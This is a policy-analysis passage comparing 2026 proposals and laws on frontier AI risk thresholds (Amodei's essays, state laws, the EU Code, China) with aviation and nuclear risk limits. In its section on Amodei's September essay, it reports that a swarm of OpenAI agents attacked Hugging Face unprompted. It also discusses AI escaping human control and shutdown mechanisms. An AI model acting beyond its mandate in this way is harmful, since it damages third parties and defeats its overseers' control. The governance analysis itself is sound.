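OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules in 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, lists the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits, and conditions that models must meet for government procurement. The institute argues that these requirements depend on one another and on prerequisites that OpenAI leaves unstated, though they look like a list of separate obligations. In June, OpenAI also raised the idea of a multilateral body that could "slow frontier development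 if necessary".

Over about five weeks that summer, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a plan. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* compares them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a body like FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers. The industry would fund it, the government would oversee it, and it would start with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted an international forum like the IAEA that would use access to models and markets as leverage. All three wanted independent tests before release and a single body to set standards, certify compliance and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous.

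Any body with that last power would in practice set an acceptable level of risk, even if it never wrote one down. To that extent, the three executives did ask for someone else to decide. But without a published limit, companies would have little protection against favouritism.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and Amodei's essay

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, the use of AI to build better AI. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI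 Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they wanted to be able to pause later but did not want a pause now.

The statement is evidence of what employees think, but it does not commit their employers to anything. It also does not specify what would trigger a slowdown. A government that had built all the tools would still need to decide when to use them, and a risk threshold would be one way to do that.

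Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that the time to slow down had come. He gave two reasons. AI had started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

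- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law gets in the way.
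- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would allow time for public deliberation. His plan was mostly about gaining time for safety research. He estimated that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not estimate how large the risk was or how far it would have to fall before the industry could speed up again.

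Other executives mostly agreed with him. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports support from Altman, Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Altman made the same commitment on embedded evaluators and welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but did not think companies needed to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption.

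Critics outside the industry asked why the companies should be in charge of this. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the leaders of the US Senate, asking that any federal framework empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. This was a much clearer request for government-set limits than any developer had made by then, although these groups did not propose a probability either.

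President Trump rejected a slowdown, and that month he obtained only a voluntary agreement from the companies to police themselves.

### October to December 2026

In October Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from human control. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that independent evaluators under the Commerce Department would decide whether a model posed such a risk. Only that department could bring a case, and only federal judges in Washington could halt the model.

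The 50-death figure only defines how large a disaster the law would cover, though Truthout's headline could suggest that Anthropic would tolerate up to 50 deaths. The bill doesn't say how likely such a disaster must be before the government can act. Nearly every capable model carries some chance of contributing to 50 deaths, so the government's power to block one would depend on how a judge understood "imminently risk". A judge who read it as "more likely than not" would allow a model with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, while one who read it as "a real possibility" might block much safer models. Adding "with a probability above X per year" would settle the meaning, but it may not be possible to estimate that probability.

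The same month, Anthropic and OpenAI advised California, whose governor had ordered recommendations on additional safety measures for the most powerful systems. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, compares their submissions. Anthropic wanted the state's attorney general to be able to ask a court to suspend a model's release, internal use or further development once an independent assessment had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and use them when a serious threat arises, for instance by stopping a training run, isolating an agent or cutting off its network access. It also proposed yearly audits of whether companies follow their published policies, and common evaluation standards written with NIST. Anthropic's proposal gives a court the final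 say on when to stop, while OpenAI's appears to leave the first judgement to the developer.

In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared recent statements by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and described them as "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

The companies made their strongest requests yet on 30 November. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits that day. Hassabis endorsed a proposal by the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact built on the principle that humans must always control AI. That is closer to a red line (something ruled out whatever the safeguards) than to a risk threshold, because no probability of losing control would be acceptable. Altman and Brockman published their proposal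 for common capability thresholds, which would limit how far AI may surpass humans. They warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far enough beyond their understanding.

Amodei proposed five principles for legislation in a second essay, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait.

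The last principle is the most relevant to risk thresholds. Amodei wants the government to block models that exceed certain capability thresholds, set by a qualified agency, without matching improvements in safety. The government would do much more than enforce limits that companies chose, and a company could no longer raise a threshold when its model was about to reach it. Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. To decide what counts as a matching improvement, the agency would need some idea of how much risk should remain, so it would have to choose a risk threshold at least informally.

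Some lawmakers considered this inadequate. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who does not think slowing down is enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a ban on superintelligent AI.

### The requests side by side

| Date | Statement | What governments would do | Probability named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | OpenAI's call for an IAEA-like authority | Coordinate a slowdown | No |
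| February 2025 | Frontier Model Forum brief | Perhaps join a wider discussion on choosing acceptable risk | No |
| February 2025 | Anthropic statement for the Paris summit | Enforce publication of company-chosen limits and support testing | No |
| 2026 | OpenAI's federal blueprint | Require tests and audits | None reported |
| June 2026 | Anthropic framework | Require tests and block models found too risky | No |
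| Summer 2026 | Hassabis's plan | Oversee an industry-funded testing body | None reported |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Prepare to coordinate a slowdown | No |
| September 2026 | Amodei, first essay | Require embedded evaluators and coordinate a slowdown | No |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft bill | Test models and block them through a court | None reported, but a severity of 50 people or $1 billion |
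| October 2026 | OpenAI's submission to California | Enforce company policies and shutdown duties, and set testing standards | None reported |
| November 2026 | Altman and Brockman's memo | Apply common capability thresholds | None reported |
| November 2026 | Amodei, second essay | Choose capability thresholds, test models and limit the pace | None reported |

AI developers' requests have moved from disclosure towards government control, mostly within six months in 2026. Their rarest request is still for governments to choose how much risk is acceptable. The Forum discussed that choice openly but did not assign it to governments, and in his second essay Amodei asks for something similar only in terms of capabilities.

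### Executives' odds and companies' limits

No developer appears to have published the probability of catastrophe that it would accept from its own models. Behrens and Özcan found no such figure in the frameworks they reviewed in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum's later report describes a second kind of limit, which applies after a model has reached a capability threshold and the company has added safeguards. To set this limit, a company would have to state how much risk may remain. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce" potential harms. All three companies imply that some level of risk is acceptable without specifying that level.

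The executives give numbers more readily for AI in general. At an Axios event in September 2025, Amodei put the chance of things going really, really badly at 25%. Musk said in 2024 that he roughly agreed with an estimate of 10% to 20% for AI ending humanity. If Amodei's 25% covered fifty years at a constant annual risk, that risk would be about 1 in 170 per year.

These figures are guesses about the effects of the whole technology, including what governments and criminals do with it, over no stated period. Amodei's may include outcomes much less severe than extinction. It would therefore be unfair to compare them directly with a threshold for a single company's model. But given these figures, it is odd that the frameworks contain no probabilities. If an executive can put a rough number on the overall danger, his company can at least say what share of that danger it would be willing to add.

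In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and societies do. That is a good reason not to treat a 25% risk as fixed, but it doesn't justify going without a limit, since regulators limit risks precisely because companies can reduce them. According to thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei also wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He did not say how small they would have to be.

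### Do the proposals favour large companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of the requirements, but that the requirements would not work for the many small, customised models that other businesses use. Startups and open-source developers lack the legal and security teams of the big three, and stricter rules could protect the companies already ahead.

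The proposals address much of Sacks's complaint about fixed costs by exempting small developers. Anthropic's framework would exempt any company below set revenue and spending limits, however many models it made. The exemptions do less for a startup approaching those limits. Lawfare notes that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from compliance costs, and safety advocates object that small models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download and modify them. A risk threshold would not remove the burden on small companies either, because they would find it at least as hard as Anthropic to prove that their models stay under a risk of 1 in 100,000.

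## Has any government set a number?

Since 2023, governments have written many figures into AI rules, including amounts of training computation, company revenues, reporting deadlines, fines, and the size of the disaster that developers must plan for. But as of December 2026, no government appears to have set an acceptable probability for such a disaster. Most of the rules leave that judgement to the developer.

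| Instrument | Force | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Severity given in figures | Maximum probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Binding Act, voluntary Code | The developer, subject to review by the European Commission | None | None |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | The developer | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
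| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from January 2027 | The developer | Same as California | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Binding, mostly from January 2027 | The developer, with outside audits | Closely follows California | None |
| UK guidance of 2023 | Voluntary | The developer | None | None |
| China's generative AI measures and test standard | Binding measures, recommended standard | The state, mostly for harmful content and security | None reported | None, but numeric test thresholds |
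| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | Voluntary | Left to future rules | None reported | None reported |
| US executive order and White House accord of 2026 | Voluntary | The developer | None reported | None reported |

### The EU's acceptance criteria

The EU has gone furthest towards putting a public authority in charge. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that those models' capabilities could cause. The Act defines risk by probability and severity, but sets no maximum for either. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, gives the details. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

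Signatories must describe and justify "how they will determine whether the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable". In other words, the EU requires each developer to have a limit but lets the developer write it. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer defines tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached.
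2. It estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
3. It decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin in case its tests missed something, the model improves later, or people get around the safeguards.
4. It proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it adds safeguards and assesses the model again, and it restricts, withholds or withdraws the model if necessary.
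5. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, its unredacted framework and a report justifying the decision.

The estimates need not be numerical. A developer can call a risk "moderate", or place it on a grid as unlikely but high in impact. The Code's quantitative example is a grid of "X-Y%" against "X-Y EUR damage", and the developer fills in the values. The template in GovAI's 2024 paper also used X and Y in place of values, and Markus Anderljung, who worked on that paper, helped lead the drafting of the chapter. The Code largely follows the paper's advice to rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates as a further input.

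The chapter is still stricter than a voluntary company policy. Signatories promise not to proceed with a model whose risk they have judged unacceptable. Their frameworks must also be "state-of-the-art", so a developer would struggle to defend its methods if its peers used much better ones. That requirement should encourage developers to follow the most careful company, whereas the provisions about competitors in their own frameworks encourage them to follow the least careful. But the chapter contains the loophole that Williams and colleagues suspected, because it exempts a model from the security commitments if anybody can download a more capable one.

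The Commission can also challenge a developer's judgement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them apply from 2 August 2026. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so a developer cannot assume that officials will accept its criteria. If the Commission recalled a few models and explained why, other developers could infer how much risk it tolerates. A limit could develop case by case without anyone publishing a probability.

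In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that nobody in the AI Office had the job of following developments at the frontier. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers, but feared that hundreds of models would pass the EU AI Act's compute threshold within a few years. By December 2026, the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

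### California chose the size of the disaster

California's legislature took a different approach in SB 53, which became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

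- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of such models must publish and follow a safety framework if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must cover the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The legislature chose how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic, but each developer chooses which capabilities are too dangerous and, at least implicitly, how much risk it will accept.

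A developer can also change its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company whose next model would exceed one of its limits could raise the limit first and still comply with the law, as long as it explained the change honestly.

The severity figure was a political choice, and it changed during drafting. A 2025 California State Assembly summary of an earlier version of the bill gives it as more than 100 people, while the Assembly's September summary gives more than 50. The $1 billion damage figure did not change. Both figures are probably rough markers of a very bad event. Taken literally, they would make one death or serious injury equivalent to about $20 million of damage, but lawmakers probably did not intend that exchange rate.

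California's definition excludes risks from information that a model provides if people can already get it, in substantially similar form, from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore use a library or a search engine as a baseline, but not a rival's chatbot, a question that many company policies leave open. For dangerous information at least, California measures marginal risk against something close to a world without frontier AI, which avoids the rising baseline that Williams and colleagues warned about.

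From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require these reviews to cover the severity figures or the lack of a probability.

### New York and Illinois followed

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the state then amended it. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports that the amendment defines large frontier developers by revenue instead of computation and leaves the core transparency duties mostly intact. The amending bill, on the New York State Senate's website, has the same severity figures as California's law and also lets developers define their own thresholds. Under the bill,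 a fall in share value doesn't count towards the billion-dollar figure.

Under the law, New York's attorney general can seek a fine if a large developer "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", so the state would enforce limits that developers set themselves. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is negligible. A developer could owe millions for sometimes breaking a strict framework but would owe nothing under this provision if it followed a lax one, which gives companies a small reason to promise less.

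Large developers also need a current disclosure statement before they can develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not how dangerous the model is.

The original RAISE Act required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Read literally, that would exclude almost every risk that a threshold is meant to catch, because even a disaster with a 1 in 100 chance is not probable. Courts may read such phrases more loosely. The amendment replaced the whole article, and the new definition uses California's "foreseeable and material".

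Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely resemble those of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) classifies the bill as broadly bipartisan. The main novelty is that developers must hire independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, and the rest take effect later.

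The auditors check whether a developer follows its own framework. Another law firm, Akerman, wrote before the signing that the bill does not "empower Illinois to say which models or outputs are good or bad", and compared it with US securities law, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves investors to judge them. Audits should make developers' promises more reliable, which matters because neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify compliance. But a company that had promised very little could still get a clean report.

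### What severity figures leave undecided

The state laws specify some of what a risk threshold needs: the type of harm, the severity and part of the baseline. Instead of a numeric probability, they use only the words "foreseeable and material".

Two companies can read those words very differently. If one considers a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 too small to be material and another sets its threshold at 1 in 100,000, the same law would require the second to deal with risks a hundred times smaller. A court might eventually decide what "material" means, but probably only in a dispute over one company's conduct, and perhaps only after a disaster.

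The definition also sets a single severity threshold, whereas an F-N curve would set lower acceptable probabilities for larger harms. An attack that injures 51 people and a pandemic that kills a million both count as catastrophic, with no stricter standard for the pandemic. If one model had a 10% yearly chance of contributing to the attack and another had a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of contributing to the pandemic, the expected casualties would be about 5 a year for the first and 1,000 for the second. A developer or an official could not tell from the definition's severity figures that the second model is more worrying.

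The state laws would not stop a model's release even if everyone agreed that its risk was material. A catastrophic risk triggers duties to assess, mitigate, publish and report, and the developer's framework must cover how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. No provision sets a level of risk at which the developer must not deploy. The EU's Code does contain such a rule, but the developer applies it using its own criteria.

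The laws don't cap the total risk either, because they address each developer separately.

It would be unfair to call these omissions drafting errors. California's legislature said it meant to "create more transparency", and a disclosure law can work without a maximum probability. Severity is also much easier to legislate than probability, since lawmakers can pick a number of deaths without estimating anything. The published assessments may help a later legislature that wants to set a limit on probability, but "50 people or $1 billion" is not such a limit. Anthropic's draft federal bill of October 2026 uses nearly the same figures and also lacks a maximum probability.

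### Guidance in the UK and test thresholds in China

The UK has relied on guidance. Its 2023 *Emerging processes* let companies decide the level of each risk threshold, as the Seoul commitments did a year later. The global pact that Andy Burnham proposed in November 2026 would not need a number either, because it would rule out loss of control altogether.

Of the governments covered here, China's has the most formal control over whether a model reaches the public. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes measures in force since August 2023, under which providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold core socialist values, do not discriminate and are adequately reliable.

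China has come closest to a numeric standard. In April 2025 it issued GB/T 45654-2025, a recommended technical standard that covers 31 categories of risk and includes quantitative thresholds for evaluations. Zhang and colleagues see this as a sign that Chinese regulators are willing to impose safety standards based on capabilities. That may be too optimistic for catastrophic risks because, as they acknowledge, the current rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. Those are much easier to count. A tester can ask a model a thousand questions and record the share of unacceptable answers, but no test gives the probability that a model will contribute to a pandemic in a given year.

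China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework, first released in 2024 and updated in September 2025, names weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among the risks. It grades risk by where a system is used, its scale and its level of intelligence. The Framework isn't binding, and its grades are meant to inform later rules. Separate emergency guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity to help officials respond, but they set no limit on how likely an incident may be.

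For their own analysis, Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as an event that could cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. They find this consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster plan and with California's definition. Governments with very different political systems therefore have similar ideas of how bad a catastrophe is, which might help if they ever negotiated a common threshold. They would still have to agree on how much probability to accept, which would be harder.

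China's frontier capability limits come from outside the government. In July 2025 the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier developers to maintain similar frameworks. This would move China closer to the American and European approach, in which companies write the thresholds and the state makes sure they have some.

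### Does a probability exist anywhere?

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes the broadest published claim that no government has set a number. Levy and Perl write that no major framework defines acceptable risk in quantitative terms, including the EU AI Act, the main US risk management framework, the Council of Europe's AI convention and China's framework. They are promoting a statistical test that would need such a number, so they have an interest in finding it missing, and their survey of the law is short. However, the legal texts in the EU, California and New York support their claim.

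China's required test thresholds are a quantitative standard of a sort, so Levy and Perl are right only if "acceptable risk" means a probability of harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. It calls government thresholds for AI-enabled cyberattacks "vague or high-level" and adds that nobody has published an authoritative, universally accepted set of the thresholds that ministers promised in Seoul.

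These surveys date from the first months of 2026. The Illinois law came later but follows the existing template. No major AI law or code appears to contain a probability threshold, though a small country or specialised regulator may have set one that neither group of researchers noticed.

AI inside machines that governments already regulate is a partial exception. A neural network that flew a passenger jet would presumably have to meet aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, and Levy and Perl note that European aviation bodies are working out how to certify such networks. But that limit applies to aircraft, so it would not cover the same developer's chatbot, even if the chatbot could help kill many people.

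### Decisions without a number

Officials still have to make decisions about particular systems. In early 2026 OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues report that central regulators soon restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies, citing data security. China's computer emergency response team had warned that OpenClaw could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or core production data. Regulators hardly needed a probability for this, because they could name the fault and were restricting only users the state already controlled.

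The US federal government has also acted on frontier AI without publishing a numeric risk limit. An executive order of June 2026 dealt with voluntary access to models before release. Such access can show officials what a model can do, but not how much risk they should accept. If they found the risk too high, the developer would presumably still decide whether to release the model, because the arrangement is voluntary.

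That summer the government also reportedly intervened over models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials who object to one model but not another have in effect set a limit on acceptable risk. Unless they publish their reasons, other developers and outsiders cannot tell what the limit is or whether the decision was based on safety or politics.

The White House accord of September 2026, by contrast, leaves the companies in control of their own limits. It is a voluntary agreement under which they police themselves. It has no legal force comparable to California's law, which already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and sets fines of up to $1 million for violations.

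## How do other industries set and use numeric risk limits?

Researchers who want a risk threshold for AI usually point to aviation, nuclear power and a few other industries where regulators already publish numeric risk limits. These limits apply to different things, such as a single kind of failure during an hour of flight, the chance that someone living near a reactor dies in a given year, or accidents that kill dozens of people at once. They also differ in legal force, and a company can exceed most of them without automatically breaking the law.

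Most of the figures come from four regulators. In the US, the FAA covers aircraft and commercial rocket launches, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) covers reactors. In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) wrote the general guidance on how much risk is tolerable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies similar limits to nuclear sites.

| What the limit covers | Number and unit | Regulator | Legal force |
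|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion per flight-hour, for each type of catastrophic failure | FAA, following the UK | Guidance on a binding rule |
| People near a US reactor | An extra 0.1% on their risk of accidental death, and the same for cancer death | NRC | Policy goal |
| Damage to a US reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | NRC | Guideline |
| Individual members of the UK public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | HSE and ONR | Guidance on a binding duty |
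| A UK accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | HSE | Guidance |
| A US rocket launch | 100 in a million expected public casualties per launch | FAA | Binding limit |

### One in a billion per flight-hour

The aviation figure applies to each "failure condition", meaning one particular way an aircraft's systems can fail, such as a loss of all hydraulic pressure. It does not cap the chance of a crash, though people often quote it as if it did. The FAA calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

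The binding rule requires that every catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure cause one, but it sets no numeric limit. In August 2024, a new FAA regulation, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), standardised how manufacturers must assess their systems against such requirements. The one-in-a-billion figure appears in the accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which describes an extremely improbable failure as one that is not expected to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. For engineers who calculate a probability, this means an average on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. The guidance is not legally binding, and a manufacturer may propose another way to show that it complies with the rule.

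The British Civil Aviation Authority worked out the figure for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in three steps:

1. It took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight-hours.
2. It estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10% of those accidents. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight-hours.
3. It assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance equally among them. Each one could then occur once per billion flight-hours.

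The third step was a practical shortcut. Without it, engineers would have had to analyse all of an aircraft's systems together before anyone could say whether it met the target, which the British authority considered onerous and somewhat impractical. In *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, their counterpart to the FAA's guidance, European regulators assumed "arbitrarily" that there were about 100 such conditions. An aircraft with 1,000 of them could meet the limit for each one and still miss the overall target by a factor of ten.

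The first step is also open to question. According to the trade magazine Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, the world had roughly four accidents per million flight-hours in the 1970s, of which systems caused about four per 10 million. Regulators then set the target at one per 10 million to make aviation safer. The two accounts start from accident rates that differ by a factor of four but arrive at the same target. This suggests that regulators chose a round figure they found sensible, using the accident record as a rough guide to its size.

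How strict a risk limit sounds depends on its unit as well as its number. Suppose an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour, and flies 3,000 hours a year. Its yearly risk of a catastrophe from system faults is about 3 in 10,000. If 1,000 such aircraft flew for 30 years, the expected number of these accidents would be nine.

The FAA does not treat the one-in-a-billion figure as a goal for the accident rate, and it accepts a result up to three times higher as being "on the order of" that figure. A calculation that meets the figure is generally not enough on its own. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a manufacturer cannot rely on a tiny calculated probability. The ban on single failures applies almost regardless of how unlikely the failure is, so the calculations normally concern combinations of failures.

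For example, suppose a backup pump fails unnoticed at a rate of one in a million per hour, and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours. Just before a check, the chance that it is already broken is about 1 in 1,000. If the main pump also fails at a rate of one in a million per hour, the chance of losing both in a given hour is then about one in a billion. The FAA's guidance also sets separate limits for the two parts of this calculation. Hidden faults should have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and once one is present, the chance of the failure that completes the catastrophe should be on the order of 1 in 100,000 per flight-hour or less. The calculation assumes that the pumps fail independently, so engineers also have to look for a fire, a leak or a maintenance error that could disable both.

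The guidance allows less severe failures to happen more often. The limit is about once per 10 million flight-hours for a "hazardous" failure, which could kill a small number of people, and about once per 100,000 for a "major" one, which could, for example, significantly increase the crew's workload. Each step up in severity makes the limit 100 times stricter.

The FAA exempts certain cabin evacuation equipment from the method, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine its probability. It requires particular design features or reliability tests for that equipment instead. The FAA says it keeps the numbers from the Concorde programme because aircraft designed to meet them, along with the other requirements, have proved acceptably safe in service. That record now justifies the numbers more than their original derivation does.

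### An extra 0.1% for the reactor's neighbours

The NRC's 1986 policy statement on safety goals sets two quantitative objectives relative to the risks that people already face. For an average person near a nuclear plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of dying in other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of dying from cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying from cancer due to all other causes.

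Converting the percentages into probabilities requires background rates. The NRC has generally put an American's risk of accidental death at about 5 in 10,000 per year, and 0.1% of that is 5 in 10 million per year. For cancer death it has used about 2 in 1,000 per year, and 0.1% of that is 2 in a million per year. If 2,000 people lived next to a plant, an average of one per year would die in an ordinary accident. A plant exactly at the first goal would add an average of one death every 1,000 years.

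The NRC also had to decide who counts as a neighbour. For prompt deaths, it chose people living within a mile of the site boundary. For cancer, it reduced the distance from 50 miles in a 1983 version of the policy to 10 miles in 1986. Risk falls with distance, so averaging over a larger area includes more people whom an accident would barely affect and makes the goal easier to meet.

The 0.1% is a judgement about how much extra risk is too small to matter to the people who bear it. One advantage is that they can compare it with risks they know. But if Americans started having twice as many fatal accidents at home and on the roads, the goal would allow reactors to become twice as dangerous. The goal also limits the risk to the average neighbour, so a plant beside a city has the same goal as one in a nearly empty county. The goals measure only deaths, so an accident that forced 100,000 people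 to leave their homes permanently would barely count if few of them died.

The industry had already proposed numbers when the NRC chose these goals. The NRC's history of the policy describes early proposals from the Atomic Industrial Forum, the Electric Power Research Institute and the General Atomic Company, as well as one from the NRC's own advisory committee. The NRC also consulted the public, according to Koessler and colleagues.

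The goals do not bind the plants directly. The NRC has since written that the policy statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced later guidelines, mainly on whether existing plants need upgrades. The enforceable requirements are in each plant's licence. The NRC's *Nuclear Reactor Risk* lists operating limits, procedures, and periodic testing and maintenance of equipment among them. An operator violates the licence by skipping a required test, but not by missing a goal, such as by having an estimated risk of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The NRC may respond to a missed goal by considering new requirements.

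The legal standard for the licence is again a phrase, "reasonable assurance of adequate protection". In 2024 the NRC was drafting new rules for reactors, and according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024), a key question was how to meet that standard without the many existing detailed requirements on siting, design, construction and operation. The group, which advocates nuclear innovation, described risk figures as part of the answer.

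### Measuring an earlier step: core damage

To compare a reactor with the 0.1% goal, analysts have to estimate how often the core would be damaged, how often radioactive material would then escape, where the wind would carry it, and how many people would receive a fatal dose. Each stage adds uncertainty, so regulators often use a limit on an earlier stage instead. The best known is for core damage frequency, with a US figure of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year.

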